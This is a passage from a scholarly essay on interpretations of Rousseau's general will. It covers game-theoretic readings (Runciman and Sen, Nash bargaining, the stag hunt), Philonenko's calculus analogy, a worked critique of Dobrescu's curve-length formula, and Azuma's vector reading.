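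This exception is narrower than it looks. If the weavers and the cloth sellers could only transfer money to each other, no rule could make both sides better off. A rule can benefit both only if fighting without one is costly. If each side spent 1 a year campaigning about the tariff, for instance, a settled procedure could save both sides that money. But then the conflict as a whole isn't zero-sum, since both sides would gain by avoiding the cost.

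The players may also start from very unequal positions, as in Runciman and Sen's example of a game of "fair" redistribution between a very rich player and a very poor one. Game theory doesn't show whether the starting position was fair, and unless the players already agree about that, they can't resolve it by bargaining over the rules as well. Runciman and Sen accept John Rawls's point that settling such claims requires a separate idea of fairness.

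### The general will and Rawls's justice

In 1958, Rawls developed an account of justice that is also based on a contract, though an imaginary one. In it, free people with no authority over one another commit themselves in advance to principles for judging their competing claims. As Runciman and Sen use the idea, a rule is just if everyone would have agreed to it from a position of original equality, without knowing his own place in society. They call the set of rules that pass this test S, and the set of rules that the general will clearly requires G. They make three claims about rules that coerce people.

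1. G is a subset of S. If an agreement makes everyone better off than acting separately would, then anyone could rationally accept it without knowing who he would turn out to be. The prisoners' pact of silence is just between the two of them, and the one who breaks it acts unjustly towards the other.

2. S can contain rules that are not in G. Runciman and Sen's example is a progressive income tax, which takes a larger share from higher incomes. People might all have agreed to it before they knew what they would earn, even though some of them lose by it.

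3. It can be hard to tell whether a rule outside G belongs to S, because people disagree about the principles that should decide who gains and who loses.

In the tax example, suppose one of two people will earn 100 and the other 20, and neither knows which. A cautious person might well agree to a tax that moves 20 from the higher earner to the lower, because it guarantees at least 40. Once the incomes are known, the higher earner has 80 instead of 100 and gets nothing in return. The tax may be just, but the two people have no common interest in it, so on this reading the general will doesn't require it.

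The same tax illustrates the third claim. The higher earner may object that income should reward merit, and the lower earner may reply that it should relieve need. Each might have held his principle without knowing his income, or might hold it because it suits him. Runciman and Sen think that such conflicts of principle can be genuine, which makes it uncertain what people would have agreed to in a position of equality. This problem doesn't arise for rules in G, because everyone gains from them whatever interests he already has.

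The first claim is the most open to doubt. A starving labourer and a landowner may both gain from a contract that pays barely enough to live on. Someone who didn't know which of the two he would be might well refuse it and insist on better pay. Runciman and Sen can answer that the general will doesn't *clearly* require this contract, because higher wages would also leave both parties better off than no contract. This saves the claim but makes G much smaller, because G would then contain few rules in any case where people can divide the gains in more than one way.

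### Whether anything cancels

Dobrescu objects that game-theoretic readings treat the cancelling only as a metaphor for reaching the best collective choice. He quotes Cohen, for whom the general will wills "the cooperative solution to a positive-sum game" and the will of all is the inferior result of not cooperating. This reading explains neither the "sum of the differences" nor the harm done by factions.

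He is right that Runciman and Sen add nothing up. They use each person's gains and losses, but only the order of these matters. If Anna's figures were ten times as large, she would still prefer not to contribute and would still prefer the levy to having no dyke. Their reading has an advantage over netting, which requires a day's wages to count equally for everyone. But figures that only show an order can't be added across people, so the reading has no sum for Rousseau's phrase to describe.

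One could try to restore Rousseau's arithmetic. Anna's contribution is worth −2 to her and +1 to each of her four neighbours, and the same is true of everyone else's. The five contributions together have minuses of 10 and pluses of 20, which leaves 10, or 2 for each person. This fits Rousseau's footnote on d'Argenson, in which all interests agree by opposing each person's own, because each person's wish to be exempt is opposed by the interests of the other four. However, this again nets gains against losses, so it has the same need for a common unit. The cancelling also doesn't separate the two wills, which differ here because one outcome has an enforced rule and the other doesn't.

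The reading doesn't explain why the differences should be many and small either. Two prisoners are enough for the two wills to differ, and Rousseau's great number of citizens can make cooperation harder. If each contribution to the dyke were worth 5 in total, spread evenly over a hundred citizens, a contributor would get back only 0.05 of the 3 he put in. His share in the public mishaps really would be negligible.

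Factions fit the reading only in part. If Anna, Boris and Emma used their majority to make Clara and David build the dyke alone, the three would gain 2 each, the same as under a general levy, and the other two would lose 1 each. The Pareto test rules this out, which explains why such a faction's will isn't general. The prisoners are also a faction. Their pact serves their common interest, but that interest is private in relation to the state, which wants them to confess. None of this explains the gradual decline that Rousseau describes.

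The best reply to Dobrescu is that Runciman and Sen can explain how the general will and the will of all differ, which netting the pluses and minuses can't. In the dyke game, the same five people with the same interests get nothing if they act separately and 2 each under a levy. The two wills can therefore differ without any change in what people want, as Rousseau's claim that they "often" differ requires.

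But Rousseau places the divergence between the general will and the will of all elsewhere. He claims that the general will always results when citizens are well informed and don't communicate. The prisoners know all the terms and decide in separate rooms, yet they get the will of all. Runciman and Sen could answer that Rousseau's conditions apply to people deliberating about a law, whereas each prisoner is choosing what to do. This is true, but it means the problem no longer arises in the assembly. Five selfish people would all vote for a compulsory levy for the dyke, and would be tempted to cheat only when the time came to pay.

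Rousseau's example of a man who sells his vote partly brings the temptation back into the assembly. If Anna's four neighbours are all voting for the levy, her vote makes no difference, and she can sell it and lose nothing. But if the others are split 2–2, selling her vote loses her the dyke, so she should refuse any price below 2. Selling a vote, unlike confessing in the prisoners' dilemma, is therefore not always the better choice.

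## Choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone, after 1965

Enforcing an agreement gets people out of a prisoners' dilemma, but they often have several agreements to choose from. In Runciman and Sen's example of a country with no rule of the road, people whose cars have the steering wheel on the left want everyone to drive on the right, and people whose cars have it on the right want everyone to drive on the left. Both groups prefer either rule to none, so their common interest requires a rule but doesn't determine which one.

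Runciman and Sen suggest that a majority vote could settle the choice, or a coin toss if the vote is tied. They think everyone could accept this procedure as a way out of deadlock, and that the resulting law would express the general will.

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) distinguishes two games of this sort. In the Driving Game, nobody minds which side people drive on as long as it is the same side. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple who have lost each other in a crowd must each go to either a boxing match or the ballet. Both want to end up together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Runciman and Sen's drivers are in the couple's position. The only difficulty in both games is choosing an outcome. Once people agree on one, the agreement more or less enforces itself, because nobody wants to drive on the left when everyone else drives on the right.

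Using a procedure to choose the rule raises the same difficulty, because people can disagree about which procedure to use. If 60 per cent of drivers have cars with the wheel on the left, a vote is certain to give them the rule they want, while a coin toss gives them an even chance. They will prefer the vote and the other 40 per cent will prefer the coin, though both procedures are better for everyone than having no rule. Someone who didn't know which car he would own would choose the vote, because it gives him a 60 per cent chance of getting the rule that suits him. But this argument relies on the imaginary ignorance in Rawls's theory of justice, and Runciman and Sen wanted to base the general will on interests that people already have.

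### Nash's bargaining solution

The mathematician Nash (1950) had already used game theory to give a more exact answer in *The Bargaining Problem*. He asked what two rational people should expect to get when they can cooperate in more than one way. His rule compares each possible result with the fallback outcome, which is what each person gets if they don't agree. It picks the result that "maximizes the product of the bargainers' gains" over that fallback, as Kibris puts it in a survey.

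Suppose driving on the right is worth 3 to the first group and 1 to the second, driving on the left is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and having no rule is worth 0 to both. The groups can also agree to a lottery between the two rules. If the chance of driving on the right is *p*, the lottery is worth 1 + 2*p* to the first group and 3 − 2*p* to the second.

| Agreement | Worth to each group | Product of gains, fallback (0, 0) | Product of gains, fallback (1, 0) |
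|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on the right | 3, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lottery, 3:1 for the right | 2.5, 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Even lottery | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Drive on the left | 1, 3 | 3 | 0 |

With a fallback of (0, 0), the even lottery has the largest product, so Nash's rule agrees with a coin toss. Now suppose the first group mostly drive on empty roads and can manage fairly well without a rule, so the fallback is (1, 0). The two rules are worth the same as before, but the best lottery now favours the first group by 3 to 1 and is worth 2.5 to them and 1.5 to the others.

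Nash derived multiplying the gains from a few assumptions, and the second case shows how. Measured from the fallback of (1, 0), driving on the right gives gains of 2 and 1, driving on the left gives 0 and 3, and every lottery between them gives gains that add up to 3. If the groups could divide the 3 in any way they liked, their positions would be identical. Assuming they bargain equally well and waste nothing, each should then gain 1.5, which is what the 3:1 lottery gives them. Nash also assumed that removing options the bargainers would not have chosen makes no difference, so they should still choose this lottery when only the two rules and the lotteries between them are available.

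His proof reduces every other case to a symmetrical one by changing the units in which each person's satisfaction is measured, which he could do because the units are arbitrary. If all the second group's figures were ten times as large, every product in the table would be too, and the same lottery would win. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require a common unit of satisfaction, which is an advantage over netting. But it requires more than the order of preference that Runciman and Sen used, since the figures have to show how each group ranks lotteries. A vote for or against a proposal doesn't provide this information.

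Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Rousseau's citizens know the facts about a proposal but don't communicate with one another, so it isn't clear how they could find out what their neighbours would accept. Even if Rousseau allowed them to talk, deals between groups would be close to the intrigue he wanted to prevent.

### Threats and the fallback outcome

In the driving example, the two groups' results always add up to 4. If the fallback is (*a*, *b*), Nash's rule gives the first group (4 + *a* − *b*)/2, as long as some lottery between the two rules can provide that amount. The first group therefore gains half a unit, and the second loses the same amount, if the first group raises its own fallback by 1 or lowers the second group's by 1. For example, if the first group bought heavy lorries that made lawless roads more dangerous for everyone else, the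 fallback might change from (0, 0) to (0, −1). The first group would then get 2.5 instead of 2, and the others would get 1.5.

Nash excluded such threats from his 1950 paper by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. R. B. Braithwaite included them in his 1955 lecture on game theory and moral philosophy. He described two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other if they play on the same evening. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite concluded that a fair division gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

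Rawls disagreed in *Justice as Fairness*, writing, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness". He gave an example in which Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew doesn't care whether Luke plays. By the same reasoning, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls accepted that game theory might describe how amoral egoists behave, and objected only to calling the result fair. Runciman and Sen agreed with his criticism of Braithwaite. Rawls later wrote that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*).

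Binmore thinks that the rules of fairness people follow balance power rather than replace it. On his view, an agreement lasts only if each party does best by keeping it, so it can't ignore what the parties could do to each other. This is a good reason to treat the fallback as a minimum, because people who can get 1 without an agreement don't benefit from one that gives them less. But the minimum doesn't determine how to divide what is left over. With a fallback of (1, 0), tossing a fair coin is worth 2 to each group, so both gain from the agreement, even though the first group gets less than Nash's rule would give it.

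Rawls's objection therefore applies to using the fallback to divide the gains, but not to using it to decide whether everyone gains. The second use isn't neutral either, because someone has to say what the fallback is. This is true of bargaining among both citizens and extrapolated volitions.

### Paying for the festival

In the assembly of five, the festival is kept under netting because its total is 4, but dropped under the common-core reading because David and Emma each lose 1. Under bargaining, it is kept if Anna, Boris and Clara compensate them. The three gain 6 between them, so paying David and Emma a little more than 2 in total would leave everyone better off.

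Nash showed that when two bargainers can pay each other, and money is a good enough measure of what each wants, both end up with the same profit. The same rule extends to five people, since five gains with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. Each person therefore gains 0.8 from the surplus of 4. Anna, Boris and Clara pay 1.2 each, and David and Emma receive 1.8 each, which covers their loss of 1 and leaves them 0.8 better off.

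Nash's rule also settles the case of Emma's house on the hill, where the Pareto test left open whether to exempt her from the dyke levy or compensate her. If all five contribute, the dyke produces a total gain of 7. The rule divides this equally, so everyone gains 1.4, which requires the other four to pay Emma 0.6 each.

Compensation gives the cancelling a fairly literal meaning, since part of the winners' gain wipes out the losers' loss and the rest is surplus. It also gives a meaning to "sum of the differences", if a difference is the gap between what a citizen gets with a law and without it. For the festival, the differences are 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1, and their sum is 4. The winners can fully compensate the losers when this sum is positive, but not when it is negative. If David and Emma each lost 4 from the noise, they would need 8 and the others would have only 6 to offer.

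Bargaining with payments therefore passes the same proposals as netting, but it does not leave David and Emma worse off. This is probably the best justification for netting, but not a convincing account of what Rousseau meant. His chapter doesn't mention payments, and if the will of all is a total, it still equals the general will.

Compensation is also difficult in practice because only David knows how much he dislikes the festival. If he claimed a loss of 3 instead of 1, the surplus would appear to be 2, and an equal split would give everyone 0.4. David would receive 3.4 for an actual loss of 1 and so gain 2.4, three times what he would gain by being honest. Rousseau's assembly also could not easily write the compensation into a general law, because nobody can check who hates festivals in the way that anyone can check which houses are above the flood line and should be exempt.

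The assembly could avoid payments by combining proposals. Together, the dyke and the festival are worth 4 each to Anna, Boris and Clara and 1 each to David and Emma, so everyone gains compared with having neither. But if the dyke would be built anyway, David and Emma would be better off without the festival. They have a reason to accept the package only if the other three would refuse to build the dyke alone, and each of the three would lose 2 by refusing.

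All of this assumes that the festival requires everyone's agreement. In an assembly that decides by majority, Anna, Boris and Clara can outvote David and Emma. The fallback is then the festival without compensation, and under Nash's rule David and Emma receive nothing. They could try to pay the others to cancel it, but cancelling is worth 2 to them and the others would lose 6. Requiring unanimity would protect David and Emma, but it would also give each citizen a veto he could sell, and Rousseau accepted majority decisions for ordinary laws.

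The fallback also helps explain the harm done by factions. Suppose Anna, Boris and Emma threaten to use their majority to make Clara and David build the original dyke alone. Anna, Boris and Emma would then get 2 each, and Clara and David −1 each. The total would be 4, compared with 10 if everyone contributed. Dividing the extra 6 equally gives each person 1.2 more than they would get if the threat were carried out, so Anna, Boris and Emma end up with 3.2 each and Clara and David with 0.2 each.

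Everyone does better in this bargain than under the threat or with no dyke. It therefore passes Runciman and Sen's Pareto test, although the faction takes nearly all the gains. A simple levy would have given everyone 2. But a faction needs a majority to make this threat, whereas Rousseau thought that associations short of a majority also made the result less general.

### Equality and the later cooperative readings

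Van der Veen (1980), in *Mutual Advantage and Equality in Rousseau's General Will*, thinks the prisoners' dilemma is somewhat misleading because it suggests equal gains. In the *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau describes economic cooperation as often benefiting both rich and poor, but usually benefiting the rich more. The growing gap makes the poor dependent on the rich and eventually destroys the political community. Van der Veen therefore rejects Runciman and Sen's view that a law is just whenever everyone gains from it.

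He proposes two principles. The general will first considers only laws that make both rich and poor better off than they are now and keep inequality within a limit. It then discards any of these laws if another would be better for both classes. If several laws remain, it chooses the one that leaves the least inequality.

For example, suppose the rich now have 10 and the poor have 5, and the limit requires the poor to have at least 40 per cent of what the rich have.

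| Law | Rich | Poor | Poor as a share of rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| B | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| C | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The limit excludes C. The rich prefer B to A and the poor prefer A to B, so the second principle applies and the general will is for A. But both classes would have more under C than under A. On van der Veen's reading, citizens must sometimes give up a gain they could all have, because the resulting inequality would harm them in the long run.

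Without a limit, the general will would choose C. Van der Veen calls Runciman and Sen's reading the extreme case in which the limit hardly restricts anything. He places Judith Shklar, who described the general will as a will against inequality, at the other extreme. His own position is in between, but he admits that the idea of the general will does not determine where the limit should be. This is a large gap, since moving the limit from 40 to 30 per cent would change the law in the example from A to C.

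The second principle can't settle which of the two rules the drivers should adopt, because the rules are equally unequal. For it to help, someone would have to propose a lottery, and even then the two groups would be equal only until the draw. Van der Veen avoids such ties by assuming that the rich stay richer than the poor under every law.

Van der Veen also comments briefly on the pluses and minuses. In his view, each person's will has a particular component, where private interests conflict irreconcilably, and a general component, which people find they share once they have discussed the issues. They can recognise the cancelling only after successful deliberation. This is close to the common-core reading.

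Other cooperative readings leave more of the choice open. Dagger cites Virginia Held's *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970) as explaining the general will in terms of Pareto-optimality. Optimality alone doesn't help the drivers choose between the rules, because both rules and every lottery between them are optimal. It doesn't exclude injustice either. Basu points out that a society which exploits one group so mercilessly that no further exploitation is possible may well be Pareto-optimal.

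Jones (1987), in *Rousseau's General Will, The Pareto Principle, and the Problem of Consent*, applies the idea to governments, arguing that the public interest lies in having a regime that can make Pareto improvements. He also argues that the general will is the sum of citizens' decisions about what is in the public interest. This is a sum of judgments, whereas Rousseau's sentence about pluses and minuses concerns private wills. Jones limits his reading to small, homogeneous societies, where there are presumably fewer conflicts over how to divide the gains.

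Hilail Gildin's 1983 book on the *Social Contract* is less clearly a cooperative reading. Hatch classes it with the procedural accounts, which define the general will by a vote held under the right conditions, including limited inequality and public spirit. A vote chooses between two laws that both benefit everyone, as Runciman and Sen wanted it to do for the drivers. Rousseau wanted nobody to be rich enough to buy another person or poor enough to have to sell himself, and limiting inequality in this way should also leave citizens with fewer threats to make.

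In his 1986 summary of the cooperative reading, Cohen wrote of "the cooperative solution", as if there were only one, but a positive-sum game usually has many. In Cohen's 2010 account, as Hatch describes it, citizens share a conception of their common good, know that they share it, and give it priority over their particular interests where appropriate. Such a conception could determine which solution they choose. If everyone in the assembly believed that burdens should be equal, they would choose the simple levy over the faction's bargain. But the general will would then depend on a principle that citizens already hold, and could not be calculated from their private wills alone.

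### Rousseau's deer hunt

Rousseau described a different cooperation problem in the *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. When early humans hunted a deer together, he wrote, each knew that he had to stay at his post. But if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he chased it "without scruple" and cared very little that his companions had lost their prey. In *The Stag Hunt* (2004), Skyrms calls the game based on this story "a prototype of the social contract".

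Binmore gives it the following figures, with Adam's result first and Eve's second.

| | Eve hunts the deer | Eve chases a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Adam hunts the deer | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Adam chases a hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Eve stays at her post, Adam gets 4 by staying and 3 by leaving, so he should stay too. If she leaves, he should also leave. The game is therefore an assurance game. With these figures, Adam should stay only if he thinks Eve is more than two-thirds likely to stay.

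Talking doesn't necessarily help. Binmore points out that Adam wants Eve to hunt the deer whatever he plans to do himself, since this raises his result from 0 to 4 if he hunts it too and from 2 to 3 if he leaves. He would promise to hunt the deer in either case, so Eve learns nothing from his promise.

Larger groups make the problem worse if one deserter is enough to let the deer escape. In a party of five where each hunter is 90 per cent likely to stay, there is about a 66 per cent chance that a given hunter's four companions all stay. This is just below two-thirds, so with the same figures he should go after a hare, even though all five prefer the deer.

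Rousseau's story doesn't fit the game perfectly, because distrust isn't why the hunter leaves. *Assuring Cooperation* stresses his lack of foresight, quoting Rousseau's remark that such people "did not even think of the next day". If the hunter is hungry and values his share of the deer at 2.5 instead of 4, the hare is better for him whatever the others do. But if all the hunters feel this way, each would still prefer 2.5 from the deer to the 2 he gets when they all chase hares, so the hunt becomes a prisoners' dilemma.

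The *Social Contract* is also closer to a prisoners' dilemma than to the deer hunt, at least where it deals with obeying laws. A hunter who deserts reliable companions loses by it, getting 3 instead of 4. But the man in Book IV who separates his interest from the common one comes out ahead, so he must be compelled to obey as well as assured that others will.

Enforcement still requires trust. *Assuring Cooperation* argues that in practice every solution to a prisoners' dilemma leads to an assurance game, because people fear an authority only if they expect enough others to fear it. The assembly's fine for not contributing to the dyke works only if Anna believes that her neighbours will support whoever comes to collect it. Van der Veen adds that some citizens would willingly pay their share but don't because they think others won't. If Anna expects the assembly to collect the fine, she has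 a reason to pay her share even if she is selfish, and her more public-spirited neighbours have a reason to believe that she will.

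## Readings from calculus and vectors, 1968 to 2011

Rousseau says that the general will results from a great number of small differences, but neither bargaining nor the prisoners' dilemma explains why the differences should be many or small. Infinitesimal calculus might, because it finds exact answers by dividing a quantity into ever more and smaller parts. From 1968 the French philosopher Alexis Philonenko argued that Rousseau took his terms from calculus. According to Dobrescu, this became the dominant interpretation in the French-speaking world, while English-speaking scholars discussed game theory and Condorcet, and the two groups took little notice of each other.

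### Philonenko's integral

One way to find the length of a curve is to replace it with many short straight lines. A hexagon drawn inside a circle of radius 1 has a perimeter of 6. With 12 sides the perimeter is 6.212, and with 96 sides it is 6.282, while the circle's circumference is 6.283. Each side is slightly shorter than the arc it replaces, but the total error shrinks as the sides become shorter and more numerous. The exact length is an integral, the limit that these sums approach.

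In a 1986 dictionary article on the *Social Contract*, which Dobrescu quotes at length, Philonenko compared one person's difference from another to one of these tiny lines. In his account, the general will integrates all these differences, and it can't err because the errors compensate for one another. The vocabulary of the time supports him. Eighteenth-century mathematicians called an infinitely small increase in a quantity its "difference" and described integration as summing, so "sum of the differences" could have sounded technical to Rousseau's readers.

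In this picture, the method stops working when citizens merge into factions, because their differences become fewer and larger. Philonenko wrote that this leaves large masses of opinion with a purely arithmetical difference between them, which is rule by parties. Similarly, a triangle inside the circle has only a few long sides, and its perimeter of 5.196 falls short of the circumference.

Philonenko had put the idea more abstractly in his 1968 book on Kant and Fichte. Borrowing from Leibniz, he described the general will as the law of a series whose terms are the citizens. In the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the will of all would be like the sum, 20, and the general will like the law, "add 2", which is not itself a term. This separates the two wills clearly, but Philonenko used the word "integral" both for a law of this kind and for the length of a curve, which are different things.

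Philonenko didn't think an assembly could do the calculation. He used the analogy as a guide to thinking about the general will. In 1984 he wrote that nothing is harder than finding in Rousseau's text a way for the general will to leave the "steel circle of the universal" and acquire concrete content. Dobrescu says that Philonenko relied on the legislator to supply that content.

The calculus reading also explains Rousseau's sum better than it explains the cancelling. Each side of the hexagon is shorter than the arc it replaces, so all the errors have the same sign and none offsets another. To show that errors compensate, Philonenko quoted the mathematician Lagrange, but Lagrange meant two errors within a single calculation. For example, to find how steeply the curve *y* = *x*² rises at *x* = 3, one can take a short step to 3.1, where *y* has risen from 9 to 9.61. Dividing 0.61 by 0.1 gives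 a slope of 6.1, which is too steep by 0.1, the length of the step. Dropping that 0.1 as negligible is a second error, which cancels the first and leaves the right answer, 6. Neither error belongs to a citizen, so the example doesn't show how one person's plus could cancel another's minus.

### How much mathematics Rousseau knew

Dobrescu mentions Rousseau's passion for mathematics but not how much he had learned. Rousseau describes his studies in the *Confessions*. As a young man he worked for the land survey in Savoy and taught himself arithmetic from books. He later studied geometry and algebra from Bernard Lamy's textbooks and moved on to Charles Reyneau's *Analyse démontrée*, which covers calculus, but he says he only skimmed it. He also says that he never got far enough to understand properly how algebra applies to geometry, and that solving a geometrical problem with equations seemed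 to him like playing a tune by turning a handle.

Finding the length of a curve by calculus is an application of algebra to geometry. Rousseau could easily have picked up the vocabulary, but he probably didn't have an actual integral in mind.

Rousseau is more comfortable with proportions in Book III, chapter 1 of the *Social Contract*, where he says that the sovereign should be to the government as the government is to the people. If a state has 10,000 citizens, the sovereign counts as 10,000 and each subject as 1, so the government should count as 100, because 10,000 is to 100 as 100 is to 1. He then warns that the number is only an example and that moral quantities don't allow geometrical precision.

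### Dobrescu's formula

Dobrescu tried to turn Philonenko's analogy into something an assembly could calculate. In his 2009 article, which the journal reprinted in corrected form in 2010, he places citizens along a horizontal axis and their interests on a vertical one. The will of all is the curve through the resulting points, and the general will is the length of that curve.

Dobrescu had drawn the graph differently in his 2007 thesis, with interests on the horizontal axis, the curve itself as the general will, and the broken line underneath it as the will of all. Rousseau's sentence gives no reason to prefer either version, which suggests that the analogy doesn't settle much.

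The 2009 version requires interests to be numbers on a single scale. Suppose the assembly of five has agreed to build the dyke and must now decide how high to make it. Anna wants 1 metre, Boris 2, Clara 3, David 4 and Emma 5. Boris's point is one step across and one step up from Anna's, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance between them is √2, or 1.414. Four such distances make a curve 5.657 long. Dobrescu calls the step across "purely formal", since it shows only that Anna and Boris are different people. The essential step is the one up, which measures how their interests differ.

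A length is not yet a height for the dyke, and Dobrescu gets from one to the other by a rule of three. If all five had simply agreed on the average, 3 metres, the curve would be flat and its length would be 4, the distance from the first citizen to the last. He assumes that the general interest exceeds the average interest in the same proportion as the real curve exceeds this flat line:

general interest = average interest × (length of curve ÷ length of interval)

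For the five citizens this is 3 × 5.657 ÷ 4, or 4.24 metres. The formula has some merits. If everyone wants the same height, it returns that height. Otherwise the result differs from the average, so the general will is no longer just the total of private wills shared out equally. However, Dobrescu gives no good reason why interests should be proportional to lengths, and the answer depends on the unit of measurement.

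| Unit | Heights wanted | General interest in that unit | General interest in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.003 | 3.00 |
| Metres | 1 to 5 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Decimetres | 10 to 50 | 301.5 | 30.15 |
| Centimetres | 100 to 500 | 30,001.5 | 300.02 |

An assembly that measured in decimetres would have to build a dyke 30 metres high, although nobody wants more than 5. The step from one citizen to the next is always 1, but the step from one height to the next is 1 in metres and 10 in decimetres. Pythagoras's theorem combines the two steps as if they were in the same unit, but citizens and metres have no common unit.

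The result also depends on where the citizens stand. Dobrescu lets them occupy any interval, but if the five stood along one of length 1 instead of 4, the formula would give 12.4 metres. To keep the example simple, he also assumes that they stand in order of their interests. If they stood in the order Anna, Emma, Boris, David, Clara, the curve would zigzag and the answer would be 8.2 metres.

The formula doesn't work better with large numbers of citizens either. Suppose 401 citizens stand one step apart and want heights spread evenly from 1 to 5 metres. Each differs from the next by only a centimetre, and the formula gives barely more than the plain average of 3 metres. The general will was supposed to come from these small differences, but they add almost nothing to the average.

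Pythagoras's theorem also squares every difference, which removes the minus signs and leaves nothing to cancel. Keeping the signs doesn't help, because the successive differences then add up to (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) + (4 − 3) + (5 − 4), which is 5 − 1, or 4. Everyone between Anna and Emma appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so cancels out. Dobrescu noticed these paired signs in his thesis and took the plus to stand for agreement and the minus for opposition, but Boris, Clara and David could all change their minds without affecting the total.

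Dobrescu's explanation of factions fails in a similar way. He argues that a faction flattens its members' part of the curve, because they all adopt one position, and that a single long line then joins one bloc to the next. Suppose Anna and Boris settle on 1.5 metres and the other three on 4. The line between the blocs is 2.69 long, much shorter than the original curve, as he says it should be. But *Quatre approches épistémiques de la démocratie et la bonne algèbre de Rousseau* (Dobrescu 2009), a conference paper, also counts the flat stretches inside each bloc. These add 3, bringing the total to 5.69, so the formula gives 4.27 metres instead of 4.24. In decimetres, the same two factions would lower the answer from 30 metres to 21.

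In the conference paper, Dobrescu tries other ways to get from the curve to a general interest. In one, the general interest is the sum of all the interests, here 15 metres, which he concedes may be a bit too much. In another, it is the average, here 3 metres. The pluses and minuses are then the gaps between what each citizen wants and the average, which for the five citizens are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. These gaps always cancel exactly, whatever the unit. This is the most literal cancelling Dobrescu offers, and it requires no calculus. But as with netting, the cancelling leaves the total at 15, so the general will is again the will of all, divided by five.

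### Agreement in threes

Dobrescu also wanted a procedure that people could follow, so he built one from Rousseau's footnote on d'Argenson, in which two interests agree by opposing a third. Anna and Boris first reach an agreement against Clara. Boris carries it into the next round, where he and Clara agree against David, and then Clara and David agree against Emma. The proposals become more general and abstract at each step until one suits everybody. Each citizen is supposed to serve as the outsider for two others, so the chain has to continue past Emma and back to Anna and Boris.

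Kato (加藤, 2019), in *ルソーの「一般意志」とは何か* ("What is Rousseau's 'general will'?"), reads the footnote similarly. With three people, each pair in turn agrees against the third, and repeating this reveals where all three agree. Kato thinks this procedure works only if people also want to harm others as little as possible, a motive he takes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*.

As a proposal becomes more general, it becomes easier to accept but leaves more undecided. For the dyke, Anna and Boris might agree on "less than 3 metres". Boris and Clara would have to loosen this to "no more than 3 metres", and Clara and David might settle for "enough to hold back an ordinary flood". By the end, all five might agree that the town needs protection from the river, but they knew that when they decided to build a dyke, and they still haven't agreed on its height.

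The procedure also does not carry out the formula. Dobrescu admits that the formula takes people two at a time and the procedure three at a time, but he accepts the mismatch in order to have something practical. In the conference paper he says that the formula and the procedure are not guaranteed to give the same result.

A series of deals by two people against a third also looks like the intrigue that Rousseau condemned. Dobrescu speaks of a two-member "faction" moving along the curve. His best defence is that the faction changes members at every step, so none lasts. The citizens may negotiate like this on his narrow reading of Rousseau's ban on communication, but not on a literal one.

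Voting is a bigger problem for Dobrescu, who argues that any vote, even one without factions, gathers people into blocs and so has the same arithmetical effect as a faction. In his view, citizens who take the calculus seriously must therefore do something other than vote, a conclusion he thinks Rousseau reached unintentionally. But in Book IV, Rousseau has citizens declare the general will by voting. Dobrescu treats this as a separate solution that competes with the mathematical one.

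### The claim to beat majority voting

Dobrescu claims that, for any distribution of opinions, his integral is better than a majority vote at approaching the right answer to a political question. He compares it with the jury theorem, under which a large majority is almost certainly right if each member is more often right than wrong, and almost certainly wrong if each is more often wrong than right. He says his integral has no such threshold.

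Suppose the assembly must choose between a dyke of 1 metre and one of 5, and only the higher one would hold back the river. The citizens' preferred heights are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres. Four citizens are closer to 1 than to 5, so the low dyke wins the vote. The average is 2 metres, and Dobrescu's formula raises it to 2.24, which is closer to 5 than the majority's choice of 1 is. He adds that everyone shares in the improvement because the result is a consensus.

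But the formula raises any positive average, because a curve is never shorter than the interval beneath it. If the river never rose above 1 metre, the majority would be right and the formula would move the average further from the right answer. Dobrescu rules this out by putting the right answer at the top of the scale and the wrong one at the bottom, which an assembly can't do unless it already knows which answer is right.

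Most of the improvement in the first case comes from averaging, which alone raises the height from 1 metre to 2. The conference paper makes the same argument for the plain average, as a safer choice than voting when nobody knows how competent the voters are. Averaging avoids the worst answer, but it also gives up the best one when the majority would have chosen it. A dyke of 2.24 metres may also be no more useful against a 5-metre flood than a dyke of 1 metre.

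### Private wills as vectors

Hiroki Azuma, a Japanese critic, uses only school mathematics in *General Will 2.0* (Azuma 2014). He published this part of the book in a magazine in 2010, and the Japanese edition followed in 2011. He starts from the difference between scalars, which have only a size, and vectors, which also have a direction. Two people who weigh 50 kilograms each weigh 100 kilograms together. But someone who moves south at 50 kilometres an hour, on a surface moving north at the same speed, stays where he is.

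Azuma suggests that private wills are vectors. The will of all is the sum of their sizes, regardless of direction, while the general will is the sum of the vectors themselves, so opposite wills cancel. He grants that mathematicians developed vectors only in the nineteenth century, and calls his interpretation an amateur's idea.

The vector reading is less anachronistic than it sounds. Newton explained in 1687 how two forces acting on a body combine, and Rousseau used similar mechanical language in his work on Poland. He could think of wills as forces without vector algebra, so the vector reading fits his language better than the calculus reading does.

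For example, three wills could be (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, 1), where the first number is support for the tariff and the second is support for flood protection. Their lengths are about 3.16, 3.16 and 1, for a total of about 7.3. Their vector sum is (0, 3). The tariff numbers cancel, leaving only support for flood protection, which all three want.

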